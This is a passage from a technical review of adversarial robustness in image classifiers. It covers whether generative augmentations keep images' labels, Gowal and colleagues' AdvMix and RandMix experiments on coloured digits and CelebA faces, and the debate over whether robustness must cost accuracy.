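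Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a distance measure that always respects labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, each image would be closer to every image with its own label than to any image with another. One could then keep one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the closest example, which would always be correct. By the same reasoning, anyone who could state the complete set of label-preserving versions of every image would already have solved the classification problem. Real sets are approximate, so it matters how many images they include that no longer fit the original label.

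Dünkel and colleagues measured how often images lose their correct label as snow or cartoon style is added. They took 2,966 generated images that showed the right class before any change and tracked them as the scale of the change increased. They used other classifiers and a text-matching check to approve the easy cases, and two people looked at each of the rest. The share of images that no longer clearly showed their class was 2% at scale 1, 16% at scale 2, and 29% at scale 2.5.

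Lowering the scale to preserve the class makes the intended change harder to see. In the finished benchmark, which covers 14 kinds of change, people could clearly identify the intended change in only 24% of images at scale 1, compared with 84% at scale 2.5. Before filtering, many images at the scales where most changes were clear no longer showed their original class.

### The dispute over coarse and fine layers

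StyleGAN builds an image in stages, from a coarse grid of a few pixels to a fine one of 1,024 by 1,024. Each stage has its own part of the latent code, called a style. In their work on faces, Gowal and colleagues varied the fine styles, starting at 128 by 128. They left the coarse styles unchanged because these might affect the label, and said that other changes were acceptable only if one could be certain that the label would stay the same.

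In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) varied both coarse and fine styles. They rejected the concern that coarse changes could make the original label wrong, writing that "coarse stylistic changes do not alter the label (e.g. gender)".

By excluding coarse styles, Gowal and colleagues gave up changes in pose, which are realistic and useful. A woman who turns her head is still a woman of the same age, so a gender or age classifier should give her the same label.

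But the coarse styles also affect face shape, which can change the correct label. A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so its gender label can only be what observers would say, and they judge partly by the jaw and brow. Age is an even clearer case, because the original label becomes wrong if a coarse change gives an adult's face the proportions of a toddler's.

Changing fine styles can also change the correct label. For example, turning brown hair grey changes only its colour, but that matters to an age classifier. Gowal and colleagues say their method can add make-up or change skin tone. Neither should matter to a smile detector, one of the four classifiers they trained on faces. They did not name the other three attributes because of their sensitive connotations, so readers cannot judge whether colour is irrelevant to those labels.

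Poursaeed and colleagues have evidence that their images usually keep their labels. They showed 2,400 images with altered styles to crowd workers, with three workers per image. The majority chose the intended label for 98.7% of the images, and did not for the other 31 or so. For changes to StyleGAN's noise inputs, which affect only low-level detail, the figure was 99.7%.

But these images showed rooms and other scenes, cars and cats, not faces, so the study did not test the claim about gender. The correct label may also be easier to keep with scenes, because StyleGAN models are often trained on a single category, such as bedrooms, and a generator trained only on bedrooms will rarely produce a kitchen. A face generator is normally trained on both men and women, and nothing in it holds gender fixed. Even with scenes, Poursaeed and colleagues saw coarse changes add and remove objects, which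 could make the label wrong if, for example, a bedroom lost its bed.

The claim of Poursaeed and colleagues is therefore false in general. The rule of Gowal and colleagues is more cautious, but it allows or forbids changes according to the StyleGAN layer they affect. These layers are the same for every task, while the properties that matter to the label vary from task to task.

Dunn and colleagues made neither assumption in their tests. They altered the activations inside BigGAN, another image generator, at early layers to make coarse changes and at late layers to make fine ones. In one image of a volcano, the changes darkened the sky and added erupting lava and a rocky outcrop, and a classifier labelled the result a goldfish. Human judges voted on whether each altered image still showed its original class.

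### Training a classifier to ignore too much

If a change makes an image's original label wrong, testing against that label makes the classifier look worse than it is. Training on that label does more harm, because it rewards the classifier for repeating the label after the content has changed. Tramèr and colleagues call the result excessive invariance.

They demonstrated it on MNIST with pixel limits that were too loose. Their program took a test digit, looked for a similar training digit of another class (after small rotations and shifts), and changed the test digit to resemble it within the limit. They made 100 images this way for each limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits. At a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones received a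 new label that at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on.

One classifier came with a mathematical proof that it would keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change within that limit. It gave the original label to 96% of the automatic images, but its label matched the one people chose on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit can alter the correct label.

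Adversarial training had a similar effect. On images within a limit of 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network's labels matched people's answers 33% of the time, while those of a network trained adversarially at the same limit never matched. The test used few images, but the other robust classifiers also did worse than the ordinary network.

Standard tests do not detect this problem. MNIST's digits are centred and tidy, and hardly any lie between two classes, so a classifier can give the same label to a 3 and a slightly altered 3 that people read as a 5 and still score well. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts to the training made classifiers agree with people more often. At large pixel limits, these classifiers still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

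The same problem occurs with natural photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The change was no larger in ℓ2 distance than random noise that people would not notice. A classifier that is robust to every change of that size has to give both photographs the same label.

These experiments used pixel limits, but the reasoning also applies to generators. An age classifier trained on faces with randomly recoloured hair and unchanged labels will learn to ignore grey hair. Adversarial training could do more harm than random augmentation because it searches for the images with the highest loss, which will often include images whose correct label has changed.

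### Failures that come from the generator

A classifier can also fail on an altered image because the generator reproduced the photograph badly. A method that starts from a real photograph involves three images: the photograph, the reconstruction produced by inversion, and the altered version. If the classifier already gets the reconstruction wrong, the new lighting or hair colour did not cause the error. The correct label may no longer even fit the reconstruction, for example if inversion smoothed away a faint smile.

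The search procedure in Gowal and colleagues' paper generates altered versions of the photograph without first classifying the unaltered reconstruction. Inversion could therefore have caused some of the errors it finds. Reporting accuracy on reconstructions alongside accuracy on altered images would show how many.

Wong and Kolter reduce the problem by giving their model the photograph, so it has to model only the change. They say this avoids the blur typical of VAEs.

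Another solution is to start from generated images, so that there is nothing to invert. But a generated image can fail to show its intended class even before it is altered. Dunn and colleagues asked five people to vote on each of about 192 unaltered BigGAN images per experiment, and the majority rejected about 53 of them (28%) for this reason. Without that vote, many of the apparent classifier failures would have started from images that did not match their labels.

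Dünkel and colleagues found a similar gap with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, labelled only 68% of the generator's unmodified images correctly. The figure rose to 74% after they adapted the generator's text codes to ImageNet photographs, so about a quarter of the images still counted as errors before any snow was added. Some of these images probably failed to show the class, and others may have shown it in a way that ImageNet photographs do not.

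### How studies check labels

Many studies of large changes did little to check whether the changed images kept their correct labels. According to *How Real Is Real?* (2024), few publications on unrestricted adversarial examples use human evaluation. Fazlija and colleagues have since collected more than 30,000 ratings, but participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed, so the ratings don't establish whether its label is still correct.

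Edited images need to be checked for content as well as realism. In *EditInspector* (2025), three people judged each text-guided edit. By majority vote, 85% of the edits reflected the instruction, but 38% contained significant artefacts. An edit can follow its instruction and still damage the main object, so the 85% doesn't measure how often the label was preserved.

Since human judgements are slow and expensive, many researchers use a model to check whether an altered image still shows its class. The most common choice has been CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a text. Dünkel and colleagues tested a CLIP filter on images that people had labelled, and found that it removed 90% of those that had lost their class, but also 36% of the good ones. The good images it removed tended to be hard ones, so classifiers looked more robust than they were. Their own filter, which also compared each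 image with its unaltered version, removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. People checked 300 images from the filtered benchmark and found three that did not show their class.

That 1% is unusually low. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026), two people reviewed edited images, including many that CLIP had approved. Among the approved images on which they gave a definite answer, one reviewer found the subject missing in about 20% and the other in about 18%, after weighting for how the sample was drawn.

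Newer models that can answer questions about pictures also make mistakes. In *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the majority of a five-person panel about 80% of the time on whether an edit had succeeded, and was generally stricter. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026), GPT-4o checked 78,872 images generated from scratch to show a given answer and flagged 16,992 (22%) as not showing it. Another check found the answer written as text on 12,207 images, which would let a model read the label instead of recognizing the object.

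People also miss wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested a human annotator on images whose labels were known to be right or wrong. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The study mainly examines how selecting images that models fail on gathers mislabeled images along with hard ones. One of its estimates is that 47% of the labels are wrong in part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images.

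An adversarial search selects in the same way, but much more aggressively. Suppose each photograph has 100 allowed versions, and each version independently has a 1% chance of having lost its label. A perfect classifier would then score 99% on average, since it would be marked wrong only where the recorded label is wrong. But the chance that all 100 versions of a photograph kept their label is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A thorough search would find a false failure for the other 63% of photographs, so the perfect classifier's worst-case accuracy would be about 37%.

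A rate of label errors that hardly affects average accuracy can therefore badly distort a worst-case figure. The timing of the label check also matters. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, has AI models check the labels first and then favours candidates that fool more of its selection models, so any wrong labels the check misses are likely to be over-represented among the selected candidates. People review ordinary image changes afterwards, but only to confirm that the relevant text and details are still readable. Dunn and colleagues had people vote on the class after the search, using the images that had fooled the classifier, where lost labels are concentrated.

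## Adversarial mixing, a training test on worst-case changes to faces

AdvMix trains a classifier on versions of its training pictures that have been recoloured to make them harder to classify. Gowal and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and on faces, and compared it with a version that picks the new colours at random. Earlier work with generators lacked that comparison.

### How AdvMix makes a training image

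AdvMix depends on StyleGAN's ability to combine two latent codes in one picture. StyleGAN converts 512 random numbers into an intermediate code of the same length and feeds this code into each of its 18 layers. Different layers can receive different codes. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. To see what different layers controlled, they copied the codes for chosen layers from one face to another. The codes for layers that work on grids of 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 carried over the pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses. Those for the 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 layers carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Those for layers from 64 by 64 upwards mainly changed the colour scheme and fine texture.

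While training the generator, Karras and colleagues made 90% of the images from two codes so that it could handle such mixtures. Faces made from two codes were still slightly less realistic than faces made from one, scoring 5.11 rather than 4.40 on a standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

AdvMix makes each training image as follows:

1. Invert the photograph, which takes 2,000 small adjustments and gives 18 rows of 512 numbers, one for each layer. This happens once per photograph, before the classifier's training begins.
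2. Keep the coarse rows.
3. Draw a new code at random and use it for the fine rows.
4. Generate the face, classify it, and move every number in the fine rows by 0.005 in the direction that raises the loss. Do this seven times, never letting a number stray more than 0.03 from its drawn value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from five fresh draws.
6. Train the classifier on the generated face with the highest loss, using the original photograph's label.

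In symbols, each adjustment in step 4 is

$$z_\perp \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(z_\perp + 0.005\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{z_\perp}L(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel,z_\perp)),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here dec is the generator, z∥ denotes the coarse rows, and z⊥ denotes the fine rows. The clip operation moves any number outside its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range.

These settings come from sample code in the supplement by Gowal and colleagues. The code differs from their paper in two details. It varies the last ten rows, which puts the boundary at 64 by 64 instead of the paper's 128 by 128. It also continues searching for the highest loss after finding a misclassified face, whereas the search outlined in the paper stops at the first one.

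If every search runs to the end, AdvMix generates about 40 faces each time it trains on a photograph. The face experiment made 20 passes through 160,000 training photographs, which would require about 130 million generated faces. Inversion is also slow. The 500-step procedure in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) took 30 to 45 seconds per image on one graphics processor. At that rate, inverting 160,000 photographs would take one processor about 56 to 83 days.

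The limit of 0.03 is small. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) inverted faces with a similar procedure and found codes at a distance of about 31 from the average code. Spread over 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, this is about 0.32 per number, or ten times the limit. So the large change in colour comes from the random draw, and the gradient steps only refine it. AdvMix looks for worst-case changes close to each of five random fine styles, rather than searching freely through all of them.

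The random counterpart, RandMix, draws one set of fine rows and trains on the result:

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{dec}\big(\mathrm{enc}(x)_\parallel,\ \mathrm{map}(\mathrm{z})_\perp\big),\qquad \mathrm{z}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here enc is inversion and map is the part of StyleGAN that converts random numbers into a code. RandMix does not choose among several draws or take gradient steps. Gowal and colleagues did not report results for a version that picks the worst of five draws without adjusting them, so their comparison cannot show directly how much the choice and the gradient steps each contribute.

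### Coloured digits

In the first experiment, called Color-MNIST, Gowal and colleagues gave each of the ten digits its own typical colour in the training set but coloured the test digits at random. A classifier that learns to use colour instead of shape does well in training and badly on the test. Gowal and colleagues weakened the link between colour and digit in stages by letting the training colours vary more around their typical values.

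They trained a StyleGAN on the same coloured digits and treated its last stage, at 32 by 32 pixels, as the fine part. Swapping that part can give a 7 the colour of a 2 without changing its shape. At every strength of the link between colour and digit, AdvMix and RandMix did better than ordinary training, pixel-bounded adversarial training, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Pixel-bounded training helped somewhat, because small changes to pixel values include slight colour changes.

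AdvMix and RandMix could both do well here because the generator produced all the colours about equally often. To distinguish the two methods, Gowal and colleagues made some colours rare by training the generator on skewed sets of digits. In one set of experiments, most of the generator's training digits were zeros, or zeros and ones, so the colours of the other digits were rare. In another, they allowed only red, green and blue, made most digits red, and replaced the five-layer network with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The percentages below are accuracies on the randomly coloured test digits.

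| Generator's training digits | Classifier | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, ten colours | Five layers | 99.11% | 99.19% |
| Mostly zeros and ones | Five layers | 98.87% | 99.07% |
| Mostly zeros | Five layers | 97.63% | 98.79% |
| Balanced red, green and blue | Linear | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | Linear | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | Linear | 53.56% | 85.00% |

With balanced red, green and blue, the worst-case search lowered accuracy, leaving AdvMix 3.5 points below RandMix. Gowal and colleagues suggest this may be because adversarial training can make learning unstable. But as green and blue became rare, AdvMix's accuracy barely changed, while RandMix's fell sharply. The gap was much smaller for the five-layer network, though with mostly zeros AdvMix still made only about half as many errors as RandMix. Gowal and colleagues explain that the ten original colours all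 contain some red, green and blue, so a classifier that sees a few of them learns something about the rest.

### Why rare colours escape random draws

If a variation turns up in a share p of random draws, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the variation appears in 0.1% of draws, 100 draws have only about a 9.5% chance of including it, and it takes 693 draws to make the chance better than even. RandMix draws one colour each time it uses a digit, and training lasted five passes, so any particular digit had about a 0.5% chance of ever appearing in green or blue. The variation's real frequency may have been even lower than 0.1%, since Karras and colleagues note that a generator probably has difficulty learning whatever is rare in its training data.

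Over all of training, RandMix would still have produced some green and blue digits. Five passes through MNIST's 60,000 training digits make 300,000 draws, of which about 300 would not be red. But those 300 carry only a thousandth of the weight in the average loss, so a classifier can get them all wrong and barely raise it. Random augmentation therefore gives too little weight to rare variations even when it samples them.

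AdvMix's search also starts from random draws, so how it avoids the problem is not obvious. Gowal and colleagues say that the search systematically finds the green and blue cases. But with five draws per digit, the chance that at least one is green or blue is only about 0.5%. Even if the search always chose such a draw when it had one, only about that share of its training images would start from those colours. RandMix got twice that share from the generator trained on 99% red digits, and scored 83.18%. AdvMix reached 85.00% even though green and blue were rarer, so picking the worst of five draws probably does not explain its success.

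That leaves the gradient steps, which may not be able to turn a red digit green within a limit of 0.03. With a linear classifier, they might not need to. If a little of a red 7's brightness moves from the red channel to the green one, the score for "7" changes in proportion to the difference between the classifier's weights for red and for green. Training on many such digits pushes the two sets of weights together, and once they match, a fully green 7 gets the same score as a red one. The classifier could then have learned to recognize green digits without being trained on any.

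This explanation is only a conjecture, and Gowal and colleagues do not report which colours the search reached. If the explanation is right, the most striking result in the table is weaker evidence about faces than it seems. The face classifiers were networks with several layers, which may respond differently to small and large shifts in colour.

### Accuracy on ordinary photographs of faces

The second experiment used CelebA, a set of face photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers for four of these attributes, which they numbered from easiest to hardest, but named only one, smiling. The classifiers were again five-layer networks, and their inputs were faces reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The generator was a StyleGAN already trained on 70,000 other faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

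The table gives clean accuracy. "Pixel-bounded" means adversarial training on changes of at most 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel value.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |
| RandMix | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| Pixel-bounded, 8/255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
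| Pixel-bounded, 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |

AdvMix did best on all four attributes. For smiling, the error rate fell from 9.78% to 7.71%, a relative cut of 21%. The cut was 30% for attribute 1, 13% for attribute 3 and 6% for attribute 4. According to *AFFACT* (2016), the CelebA test set has 19,962 images, so about 410 more photographs were labelled correctly for smiling. That gain is about seven times the standard error of the difference between two tests of this size, far too large to be explained by the choice of test photographs.

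Access to more faces cannot by itself explain AdvMix's gain. The generator gave AdvMix indirect access to 70,000 faces that ordinary training did not have, but RandMix used the same generator and gained only 0.14 points on smiling and lost 1.64 on attribute 4.

Random changes of this kind have also had uneven results elsewhere. Chai and colleagues raised the accuracy of a classifier for 12 types of cat from 92.3% to 93.2% by adding randomly altered, generated images to its training. On CIFAR-10, generated versions of the images did not help in either training or testing.

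AdvMix's gain looks more modest next to the supplement's results for simple augmentation methods that need no generator. On attribute 3, CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, reached 85.67%, level with AdvMix. On attribute 1, mixup reached 97.22%, about two thirds of AdvMix's gain over ordinary training. Neither method came close to AdvMix on smiling.

The other comparison is with older face classifiers. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced CelebA, already reports 92% accuracy for smiling. AdvMix therefore raised a small network to an accuracy that a more elaborate system had reached five years earlier. The experiment does not show whether a stronger network would gain as much.

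Gowal and colleagues suspect that the training and test photographs differ slightly in fine details of style, and that AdvMix overcomes this difference. The next section discusses this and other explanations for the gain in accuracy.

In examples from the supplement, brighter skin and rosier cheeks made the ordinary smile classifier more likely to label a face "smiling". Gowal and colleagues think that such pictures look like flash photographs, in which people smile more often. If so, the classifier was partly detecting the flash, and training on recoloured faces should make it rely less on that cue. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on five generated faces, and the search flipped the classifier's label from "not smiling" to "smiling" on four of them.

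### Accuracy under the search

To measure worst-case accuracy, Gowal and colleagues ran the same search on every test photograph, with ten draws instead of five and 20 gradient steps instead of seven. That allows roughly 200 generated faces per photograph.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.35% | 18.60% | 3.31% | 0.23% |
| AdvMix | 84.29% | 74.55% | 69.55% | 47.95% |
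| RandMix | 39.41% | 23.51% | 3.19% | 0.42% |
| Pixel-bounded, 8/255 | 45.01% | 56.19% | 62.71% | 5.68% |
| Pixel-bounded, 4/255 | 48.91% | 60.93% | 52.92% | 9.74% |

Ordinary classifiers did very badly, and RandMix was hardly better, even though it had trained on faces with the same kind of random recolouring. For this family of changes, random augmentation and adversarial training lead to very different classifiers. The difference is far larger than the one Engstrom and colleagues found for rotated digits, where both methods did well.

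RandMix's low scores also suggest that the search finds more mistakes than ten random draws would. Its smile classifier was trained on random fine styles, so it might label about 90% of such faces correctly, as it does with ordinary test photographs. If so, and if its mistakes were independent, 0.9036¹⁰, or about 36% of photographs, would survive ten random draws. More would survive if the mistakes clustered on difficult photographs. Only 23.51% survived the search. The same calculation predicts at least 71% for attribute 1, 19% for attribute 3 and 7% for attribute 4, but only 39%, 3% and 0.4% survived the search.

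So random recolouring alone probably doesn't account for the failures. Either the small gradient adjustments cause many of them, or the classifier does much worse on regenerated test faces than on the original photographs. If the adjustments are responsible, a face with strikingly new colours may fool the classifier partly because of an extra change too small to notice.

The results of pixel-bounded training fit that reading. This training changes each pixel value by only a few levels and never introduces a new colour scheme, but on smiling it raised accuracy under the search from 18.60% to as much as 60.93%. On attribute 3 it came within seven points of AdvMix. It helped much less on attributes 1 and 4, so AdvMix clearly gives the classifier more than resistance to small changes.

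Pixel-bounded training usually lowered clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues write that it consistently trades clean accuracy for robustness, but in their table, training at 4/255 raised clean accuracy for smiling by 0.89 points.

AdvMix's 47.95% on attribute 4 is far better than 0.23%, but it is still poor for a yes-or-no question. A program that ignored the picture and always gave the more common answer would have a worst-case accuracy of at least 50%, because changing the picture would not change its answer. Some of AdvMix's failures may be images whose original label no longer holds after the change. The attribute is unnamed, so readers cannot check whether it depends on colour.

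### How far the face results reach

AdvMix varied only fine styles, so the altered faces kept their pose, face shape and features. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels removed much of the texture that the fine layers control, because those layers work at that resolution or above. This left mainly differences in colour and tone. The test therefore measures robustness to large changes in colouring, some of which resemble new lighting or make-up, but not to a turned head or a new background.

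The tables give one figure per method and don't show how much it varies between training runs. This matters little for AdvMix's large leads under the search, but more for smaller differences. For example, Cutout, which trains on pictures with random parts covered up, raised accuracy under the search from 40.35% to 61.58% on attribute 1 but slightly lowered it on the other three attributes. There is no evident reason why covering parts of a face should protect one classifier against recolouring and not the others. If retraining the same network can shift a score by that much, AdvMix's seven-point lead over pixel-bounded training on attribute 3 is weak evidence that it works better there.

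Inversion adds another uncertainty. Abdal and colleagues found that their inverted faces were slightly smoothed and lacked minor details, and Chai and colleagues found that classifiers tend to be less accurate on rebuilt images than on the originals. Gowal and colleagues' sample code classifies each rebuilt face before altering it, but they do not report the accuracy. The ordinary classifiers had not trained on any generated faces, whereas AdvMix had trained on millions. This training could have made AdvMix better at handling the generator's flaws, an advantage unrelated to colour. RandMix's results are evidence against this as the main explanation, since it had also trained on generated faces and did about as badly as ordinary training.

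The most serious weakness is that training and testing used the same generator and the same kind of search. The test search ran longer, but it followed the same gradients and stayed within the same distance, 0.03, of random draws. A classifier trained against one search can learn to resist that search without becoming generally robust, for instance by making the gradient uninformative. Engstrom and colleagues had already shown how much a gradient search can overstate robustness to rotations. Trying several thousand random fine styles per photograph, without using gradients, would have been a simple check. Gowal and colleagues do not report this check, or a test with a wider limit or a different generator.

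AdvMix also requires knowing in advance which part of the code is irrelevant to the label. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, including Gowal, point out this difference from their own method in a later DeepMind paper, *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021). Their method needs no such division, but it has to limit the size of the change instead. A later section compares AdvMix with other methods that use generators.

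Despite these limits, the study filled part of the gap described in the paper. It showed that a classifier can learn to withstand a search over large colour changes that defeats both ordinary training and random augmentation, without losing clean accuracy. It did not establish which part of the search produces the benefit. Training on the worst of five random draws, with no gradient steps, would help answer this. If that classifier matched AdvMix, the benefit would come from choosing among large changes. If it fell back to RandMix's level, the benefit would come mostly from the small gradient adjustments.

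## Whether realistic worst cases raise or lower ordinary accuracy

AdvMix raised accuracy on ordinary photographs of faces, whereas pixel-bounded adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, and losses of 7.9 points with the method of Mądry and colleagues and 11.2 points with TRADES. Robey trained networks of two sizes with an adjustable weight on robustness, and found that raising the weight increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy.

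Training against pixel-bounded attacks may lower ordinary accuracy because any kind of robustness deprives a classifier of useful clues. AdvMix would then be an exception that needs explaining. Alternatively, the loss may come from the unnatural images these attacks produce, in which case training on realistic worst cases should generally help.

### A model in which robustness must cost accuracy

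Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numbers called features. The first feature usually matches the label, while each of the other d features is only faintly related to it:

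$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But when a classifier averages all 10,000, the noise largely cancels, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

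If an attacker can move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, they can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses the average is then almost always wrong. The first feature is safe, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not help. Take an example whose first feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.03. In unmodified data, it almost certainly belongs to class −1 and is one of the 5% of that class with a misleading first feature. Under attack, it could equally be one of the 95% of class +1 whose first feature is right. The classifier has to give the same answer in both situations. Each percentage point of clean error that it accepts by trusting the first feature gains it at most 19 points under attack, since 95 divided by 5 is 19. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general form, in which p is the probability that the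 first feature is right and δ is the clean error:

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%, regardless of the amount of training data. The best robust classifier does not use the weak features and has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

To see whether real images behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. A second experiment fits the model less well, because pixel-bounded adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it only when the training set was larger.

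Comparisons of existing networks also gave evidence of a conflict between robustness and accuracy. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su and colleagues examined 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. On one of their fitted curves, the ℓ∞ size of the change needed to fool a model falls by about half as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

### The objection that the label has changed

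In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz and colleagues dispute both findings. They require an attack to leave the original label the most probable one, and they argue that the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' model does not. They work through a version of that model with a single weak feature, in the case where the first feature already points to the other class. The attack makes the weak feature point there too, so a classifier that chooses that class is right.

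The same is true when the first feature is correct. With the numbers used above, the first feature favours the original label by 19 to 1, but the shifted weak features typically favour the other label by about 66 million to 1 (e¹⁸). Under the data distribution, nearly every attacked example has therefore changed class. So the theorem shows only that a classifier cannot classify the examples correctly and also keep their old labels after their class changes.

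Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that this reply depends on their definition. If the correct label is what a person would say, changing features that people ignore does not change the label, and the loss of accuracy is real. Tsipras and colleagues note that some models score higher than people on certain benchmarks, possibly because they use features that people ignore. The disagreement is easier to settle for large semantic variations, because a person can see that the lighting on a face has changed and check that the face is still smiling, without inferring the label from statistics.

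Stutz and colleagues point out that the 18 ImageNet models differ in architecture and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. In their own experiments, they kept the network and training method fixed and raised accuracy by adding training images. The success rate of pixel-bounded attacks hardly changed, except with adversarial training. This shows that higher accuracy does not necessarily make a network more fragile, but it does not explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

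### Training on the image manifold

To explain that loss of accuracy, Stutz and colleagues examined where attacked images lie, using their collection of transformed letters, FONTS. A known program generates these letters, so their manifold is known exactly. For each attacked letter, they searched for the nearest letter the program could have produced, and it was almost always the original. The attack had therefore moved the image almost straight off the manifold. They explain that a well-trained classifier's loss is nearly constant along the manifold, so leaving the manifold is the quickest way to raise it. A network trained on such images has to learn both the real task and noise patterns that never occur in the test set.

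A misclassified image on the manifold is different, because it could have turned up in the test set. It is an ordinary mistake that a search happened to find. Training on such mistakes should help in the same way as collecting more difficult photographs. Stutz and colleagues wrote this training as

$$\min_w\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le 0.3} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta);w),\,y_n\big)$$

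Here zₙ is the latent code of the n-th training image, yₙ is its label, dec turns codes into images, w stands for the classifier's parameters, and ζ is the change the search makes to the code.

They tested the idea on FONTS and on three collections whose manifolds had to be learned: EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CelebA faces sorted by gender. Each learned manifold again had one generator per class. They varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images and averaged the results of five networks at each size.

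On FONTS, training on the exact manifold cut test error substantially, especially with few training images. A small sample leaves large parts of the manifold empty, and the search fills in the parts where the classifier is weakest. Training with a learned generator for FONTS kept most of the benefit. The improvement was smaller but still clear on EMNIST. It shrank further on Fashion-MNIST, whose manifold was harder to learn, and on CelebA, where most of the altered faces were not very realistic.

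Stutz and colleagues then replaced the generator with a formula. They compared searching over six numbers that control shift, shear, size and rotation with drawing those numbers at random. The search restored the improvement on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and did better than the random draws. Both methods had access to the same transformations, so knowing the right ones cannot fully explain the result. The paper reports these errors only in graphs, which makes the size of the advantage hard to compare with other studies. FONTS is also a best case, because training could use the same process that made the test images.

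The study also found that, on FONTS, a network with pixel-bounded training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the accuracy of ordinary training. In a doctoral thesis, Stutz (2022) therefore attributes the trade-off to the need for more data rather than to an inherent conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training fell behind ordinary training as they added data. The two trends may occur at different training-set sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Min and others in which, for small perturbations, the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

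Training on the manifold does not replace pixel-bounded training. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), a classifier trained on worst cases from a generator had 3.21% accuracy under a pixel-bounded attack, and one trained on pixel-bounded attacks had 15.53% accuracy under an attack that searched through the generator. Stutz and colleagues combined the two kinds of training and found that a larger share of on-manifold training raised clean accuracy but reduced resistance to pixel noise.

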